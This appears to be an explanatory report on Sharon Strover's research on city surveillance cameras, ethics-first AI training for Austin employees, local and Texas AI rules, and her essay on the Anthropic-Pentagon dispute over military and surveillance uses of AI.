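Atlas Wang, an engineer who co-leads the project, developed a "differential access" model with colleagues that restricts who may see footage and for what purpose. Wang compares it to a switchboard with knobs and sliders. Users set how much they value privacy and usefulness, and the software blurs faces, hides sensitive activities or encrypts the video accordingly.

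Engineers might receive only counts from the traffic clip, or a blurred version of it. The police could search the blurred video for a collision and see faces only in an emergency. Someone who filed an open records request might get a permanently blurred copy. The model would build some of the norms of contextual integrity into software instead of relying on each employee to remember them.

Wang hopes that "individuals or communities can choose their level of comfort". Communities could do this more easily than individuals, because one camera films everyone at a junction, and those people may want different settings. Blurring faces also does not guarantee anonymity, since a number plate or a distinctive coat can identify someone. Wang acknowledges that deciding who gets access is a matter of governance that software cannot resolve. Good Systems describes how the model is meant to work but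 gives no results from a city that has used it.

Strover says that few government units have explicit rules for handling or sharing footage, which creates "a black hole of accountability". She suggests putting signs or QR codes beside cameras to tell residents who runs them and how the city uses the data. Residents would then know whom to ask, although the signs would not give them a say in the decision.

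### Training Austin's employees

In fall 2024, the City of Austin chose Strover's team to develop AI training for its employees. Brad Limov, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Azza El-Masri, a graduate student, led the project with her.

Good Systems' *Ethics First* (2026) gives the main account of the work. The team ran two surveys, one of which reached roughly 1,500 employees, or about one in eight. The city had more than 12,000, according to Austin Monitor's *Panelists explore AI's growing role in Austin's economy and policy space* (2025). More than 100 people attended six workshops. Some had never used AI, while others used it every day in ways that, as El-Masri put it, "weren't necessarily sanctioned".

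Strover called the approach "ethics-first". Employees learned to ask what problem they wanted to solve, whom the work might affect, what data they were using and who would be accountable if something went wrong. Strover said the approach's main value was not in teaching people to write better prompts.

In one workshop case, employees used AI to design a community survey without reinforcing bias. Suppose the parks department wants residents' views on a new playground. It might already have them from an earlier consultation. If it does need a survey, an online form could miss families without home internet, and an English-only form could miss residents who don't read English. An employee who pastes old responses into a chatbot might disclose names and addresses. If the chatbot writes a leading question, the employee who sends it out is still responsible. Employees taught only how to write prompts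 could produce a well-written survey without noticing any of these problems.

The team also revised some of the training cases and dropped others after employees explained how their work was really done. In August 2025 it gave the city a report, *Ethical AI for the City of Austin*. It also produced ten training videos. The eighth, on social and environmental harms, uses a comic strip about a homeless resident who asks about public housing. Strover shared the survey findings and lessons from the workshops with the GovAI Coalition, a network through which cities exchange AI policies and training materials. The team now plans a "People's Guide to AI" for the general public.

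None of this shows that employees now use AI differently. Strover said that by the end they "did want to figure out ethical ways" to apply what they had learned, but Good Systems reports no measurement of their practice before and after the training. The city could check whether unapproved use fell, or compare the work of departments that took part with that of similar departments that had not yet. The workshops alone reached less than 1% of the workforce, so any wider effect would have to come mainly from the videos.

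### Austin's rules and Texas law

The city was writing rules for AI at the same time. In an April 2025 resolution, the city council listed uses that had already begun, including detecting wildfires and routing non-emergency calls, according to the City of Austin. The council directed the city manager to require human review of every use of AI. It also called for limits on police reports and employment decisions that relied on AI alone, and for consultation with workers before AI changed their jobs.

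The city's chief information officer replied that December in *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025), promising an "AI registry" of the systems the city uses, risk assessments and updated policies. The memo does not mention the university's training, so it does not show whether the team's report influenced these plans.

By then Texas had passed House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Laake's summary, government bodies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The law forbids government social scoring and AI systems intended to discriminate unlawfully. It also generally bars governments from using AI to capture biometric data from public sources without consent where that would infringe people's rights. Only the state attorney general can enforce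 the law.

Laake wrote that compliance with the state law would fulfil most of the council's resolution. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's own summary, which includes no general duty of human review and no duty to consult workers. If the city did only what the state requires, employees could lose some of the protections the council had asked for.

The law also overrides local AI rules that conflict with state law, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Rules for a city's own departments are probably less likely to conflict than rules for private companies.

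Austin's TRUST ordinance followed a public backlash against a plan to put cameras in several parks, Bradshaw explains in *What To Know About Austin's TRUST Act*. Thompson (2026) reports in *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* that the city had twice withdrawn a $2 million contract for the cameras. The council ordered the new rules in February 2026 and passed them 10–0 on 23 April, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

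GovTech reports that departments must now assess the effect on privacy before acquiring surveillance technology or using it in a way the council has not approved. In the earlier example, a standing arrangement to send traffic footage to the police would probably count as a new use, although sending a single clip might not. The ordinance applies much the same idea as contextual integrity, since approval for one purpose does not cover all others. Good Systems does not credit Strover's team with any part in writing the ordinance.

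Chito Vela, the council member who sponsored the ordinance, wanted the public to have four weeks to read each assessment, up from two in the draft. In *Item 29*, Vela also proposed that the city manager report on emergency exceptions within 60 days instead of 120. *Uneven Eyes* (2024), a study of surveillance ordinances in US cities, found that many cities failed to publish the reports their own rules required.

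Vela also told colleagues that, even with the ordinance, they would have to answer the hard questions themselves. Shen (2026) reports in *Austin City Council approves mobile park security camera contract* that the council narrowly approved a contract for mobile park cameras to prevent car break-ins on 3 December 2026, despite continuing concern about surveillance.

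## The case for democratic control of AI

Austin can set rules for its own cameras, but city councils don't decide how the armed forces or federal agencies may use AI. In March 2026, Strover addressed who should decide this, after discussing a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon with two other professors at the University of Texas at Austin. In *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, Strover (2026) argued that neither companies nor governments should decide alone, and that lasting limits on AI have to come from the public through democratic institutions.

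### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

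The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps the military and its contractors from using it in Pentagon work. By then OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

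Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two separate legal designations, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. Strover's essay appeared three days later and mentions neither the label nor the lawsuits.

The courts have since split. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Huamani (2026) quotes Lin's finding that the law did not let officials "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

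On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The two courts applied different laws and also took different views of the government's motives.

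Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

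### Why Strover sees no hero

Strover thought Anthropic and the government were too entangled to fit the common view of a principled company standing up to an overreaching government. The Defense Department already used Claude widely, and Anthropic had connected it to the products of Palantir, a data analysis company with a large surveillance business. The military was also using some of Anthropic's tools in the conflict with Iran. Another example had come to light a month earlier. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude, supplied through Palantir, helped US forces capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

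Strover takes her model for this relationship from the history of broadcasting, which is close to her original field. Other countries set up state broadcasters, while the United States built a wholly commercial system. Its companies bargained with regulators over the terms on which they could operate and profit. A public quarrel between a company and an agency can be part of the same bargaining.

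Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues that a reputation as the moral AI provider attracts customers and could well be worth more than the lost contracts. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs saw a much bigger risk to the company, since losing the Pentagon could also cost it billions of dollars in related business. A refusal can be both sincere and good for sales, so neither estimate shows why Anthropic refused. Strover's argument does not depend on the motive, because even a well-intentioned company can later change its position or its management.

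However, company limits may be the only ones available for now. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes Congress as "largely absent", and Strover herself writes that proposed guardrails have made little progress. Anthropic's limits also had practical effects. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

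The essay does not answer this directly, but what happened next provides part of an answer. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to uphold the same principles. Schneier on Security questioned how he could, given what Hegseth and President Trump had said about those principles. A company's refusal covers only its own products, and a large customer can go elsewhere. *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reveals Limits of AI Self-Regulation, Expert Says* (Munoz, 2026) reports that Hamid Ekbia, an AI policy scholar at Syracuse University, also saw the dispute as evidence of the limits of self-regulation. These are good reasons not to rely on company limits, but they don't justify abandoning such limits while Congress delays.

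By treating both sides evenly, Strover also obscures a difference in power. The government could bar Anthropic from a whole market, and Anthropic could do nothing comparable in return. Someone can agree that the company is no hero and still want the law to protect its right to refuse.

### Surveillance that already exists

Second, Strover argues that banning the use of one company's AI for mass surveillance would leave much surveillance in place. She traces such surveillance to J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades and used it to spy on and harass political activists. Reforms followed, but in her account the impulse to surveil people continued with new technologies.

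Her main evidence is 2020 data from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the federal agency that surveys police departments. In cities of more than 1 million people, every department used body-worn cameras and licence plate readers. About 92% analysed social networks in their investigations, and 46% used facial recognition. About 77% used predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime is likely or who may be involved.

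The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) confirms the figure for licence plate readers from the same survey. The other figures probably come from the Department of Justice's *Local Police Departments, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020* (2023), although that report's published highlights do not include them. The three lower percentages match a group of just 13 departments, of which 12, 10 and 6 used the tools. If there were 13, one more department with facial recognition would have raised that figure from 46% to 54%. The percentages describe the largest cities well enough but are a poor guide to the rest of the country.

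One of Strover's claims about predictive policing in the rest of the country looks wrong. She cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil* for a national survey in which 38% of police departments used predictive tools, and for a forecast that most would use data to predict crime by 2020. Strover writes that the forecast "proved too conservative". But she also reports that use falls below 50% in communities of fewer than 250,000 people, which most American police departments serve by a wide margin, so by her figures the forecast was probably too high.

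In a University of Michigan survey of the state's local governments, only 2% said that their police already used predictive tools, according to CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools*. Another 51% did not know, so the true figure could be much higher. This lack of knowledge also supports Strover's broader concern, because local officials can hardly supervise a tool if they do not know whether their police have it.

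Her case is stronger at the federal level. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses facial recognition from Clearview AI, and its parent department uses Webloc to identify and track phones. Border Patrol agents also work through local police to investigate people in ways that the agents normally could not. In an earlier survey, GAO (2021) found that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems, and 15 used systems from outside the federal government. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start tracking their employees' use of these outside systems.

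Strover quotes Emily Tucker of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology: "All data are police data." San Diego's streetlights are an example from Strover's own research.

This does not make Anthropic's refusal pointless and may make it more valuable. A license plate reader in one city and a camera in another are separate tools until somebody combines their records. If government agencies already hold most of the data, they may lack only the software to search and interpret all of it, which an AI company would supply. Strover warns that tools designed for the military could spread to every level of law enforcement, but she does not consider whether a supplier's refusal could slow that spread.

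### Emergencies and the right to decide

Strover next discusses how governments use the words "safety" and "emergency" to justify new powers. Her example is the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against it, argued that it gave the executive too much power and weakened privacy rights. The Bush administration also wiretapped people without warrants if it believed they were connected to al-Qaeda. Strover adds that the government has used domestic security powers disproportionately against Black and Brown communities, political progressives and Muslims.

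The Pentagon later excluded Anthropic with immediate effect on urgent national security grounds, as Morse describes. Lin found no credible threat behind the designation in the San Francisco case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, whereas the appeals court found "ample support" for the one it reviewed. Judges could check the claim of urgency, but they reached opposite conclusions about closely related decisions.

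The appeals court majority also stated the main objection to letting a company set the limits, writing that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The leader of a coalition that had urged Hegseth to cancel the contract argued similarly in the Washington Examiner's *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* that a company's terms of service should not override lawful military decisions. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president.

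Strover agrees that a company should not have the final say, but she disputes the idea that winning an election settles the question. She quotes the philosopher Bonnie Honig, who describes a form of popular sovereignty in which democratic legitimacy comes from people acting together rather than from institutions governing from above. Strover was thinking of the people who took to the streets of Minneapolis earlier that year.

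Her history also suggests a more practical reply, which she does not spell out. A "lawful purposes" clause protects people only as well as the law does at the time, and the Patriot Act shows how quickly the law can change. If a contract allowed all lawful uses and Congress then permitted agencies to search Americans' location records without a warrant, the Pentagon could start using the AI for such searches without changing the contract.

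But the same history also shows that democratic publics sometimes want the surveillance Strover hopes they will restrain, particularly when it falls mostly on other people. Congress passed the Patriot Act by large majorities in both chambers, and Strover herself cites the historian Beverly Gage's finding that Hoover largely had the public's assent. South Korea, which she mentions for its extensive camera networks, is a democracy. Her argument therefore needs protections that a majority cannot easily remove, such as constitutional rights and independent courts, but she says very little about them in the essay.

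### What democratic control would require

The essay discusses remedies only briefly. Strover notes that a former secretary of the Air Force has recommended a law specifying acceptable uses of AI, but she thinks regulation may invite later violations unless the public can hold officials to account. She is more hopeful about public AI, meaning models and infrastructure built for the common good instead of private profit. Her examples are the work of the Mozilla Foundation and the Open Future initiative, experiments in Canada and Switzerland, and *Rewiring Democracy*, a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

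Public models could make schools, researchers and government offices less dependent on a few companies, but they would not by themselves restrain the state. According to the essay on Schneier's own site, the Pentagon "has plenty of options" besides Anthropic. A capable public model could become another. A government might even find it easier to use a model it had paid for, because no supplier could object. Strover does not explain how public ownership would prevent this.

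Rules on use would do more, and Strover's research on cities offers some models. Seattle has formal steps for consulting the public about surveillance, and Austin now requires its council's approval before a department puts surveillance technology to a new use. Congress could require the same of federal agencies that operate inside the country. These rules would be much harder to apply to secret military operations, because the public cannot see the plans it would need to comment on. Closed congressional committees could review such plans, but that would give the public much less control than Strover describes.

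The essay also says almost nothing about autonomous weapons, although they were half of the dispute. Its statistics and nearly all of its history concern surveillance, so the question of when, if ever, a machine may decide to kill needs a separate argument.

### Strover's other statements on AI risk

Strover discussed the dangers of AI more generally in July 2023 with Jay Boisseau, who runs the Austin Forum, a local series of talks on technology. The Austin Forum's *Making AI Good for Humans* describes a conversation about accidental and intentional risks, why some are hard to address, and how people might learn to coexist with AI. Her own projects include both intentional risks, such as the Russian agency's Facebook advertisements meant to manipulate people, and accidental ones, such as the biased survey an Austin employee might unintentionally write with a chatbot.

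She gave her Edinburgh keynote on ethical AI the same year, when Good Systems was worried mainly about harms that were already visible. *Looking Forward* (Kaleh, 2023) lists inequity, bias and disinformation among the concerns of Good Systems' researchers and partners. But they were also optimistic about what AI could do if ethics guided its design and use.

Strover does not appear to have published a view on whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems and be unable to correct or stop them, or on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Her focus on surveillance and accountability is not evidence of her views on either question.
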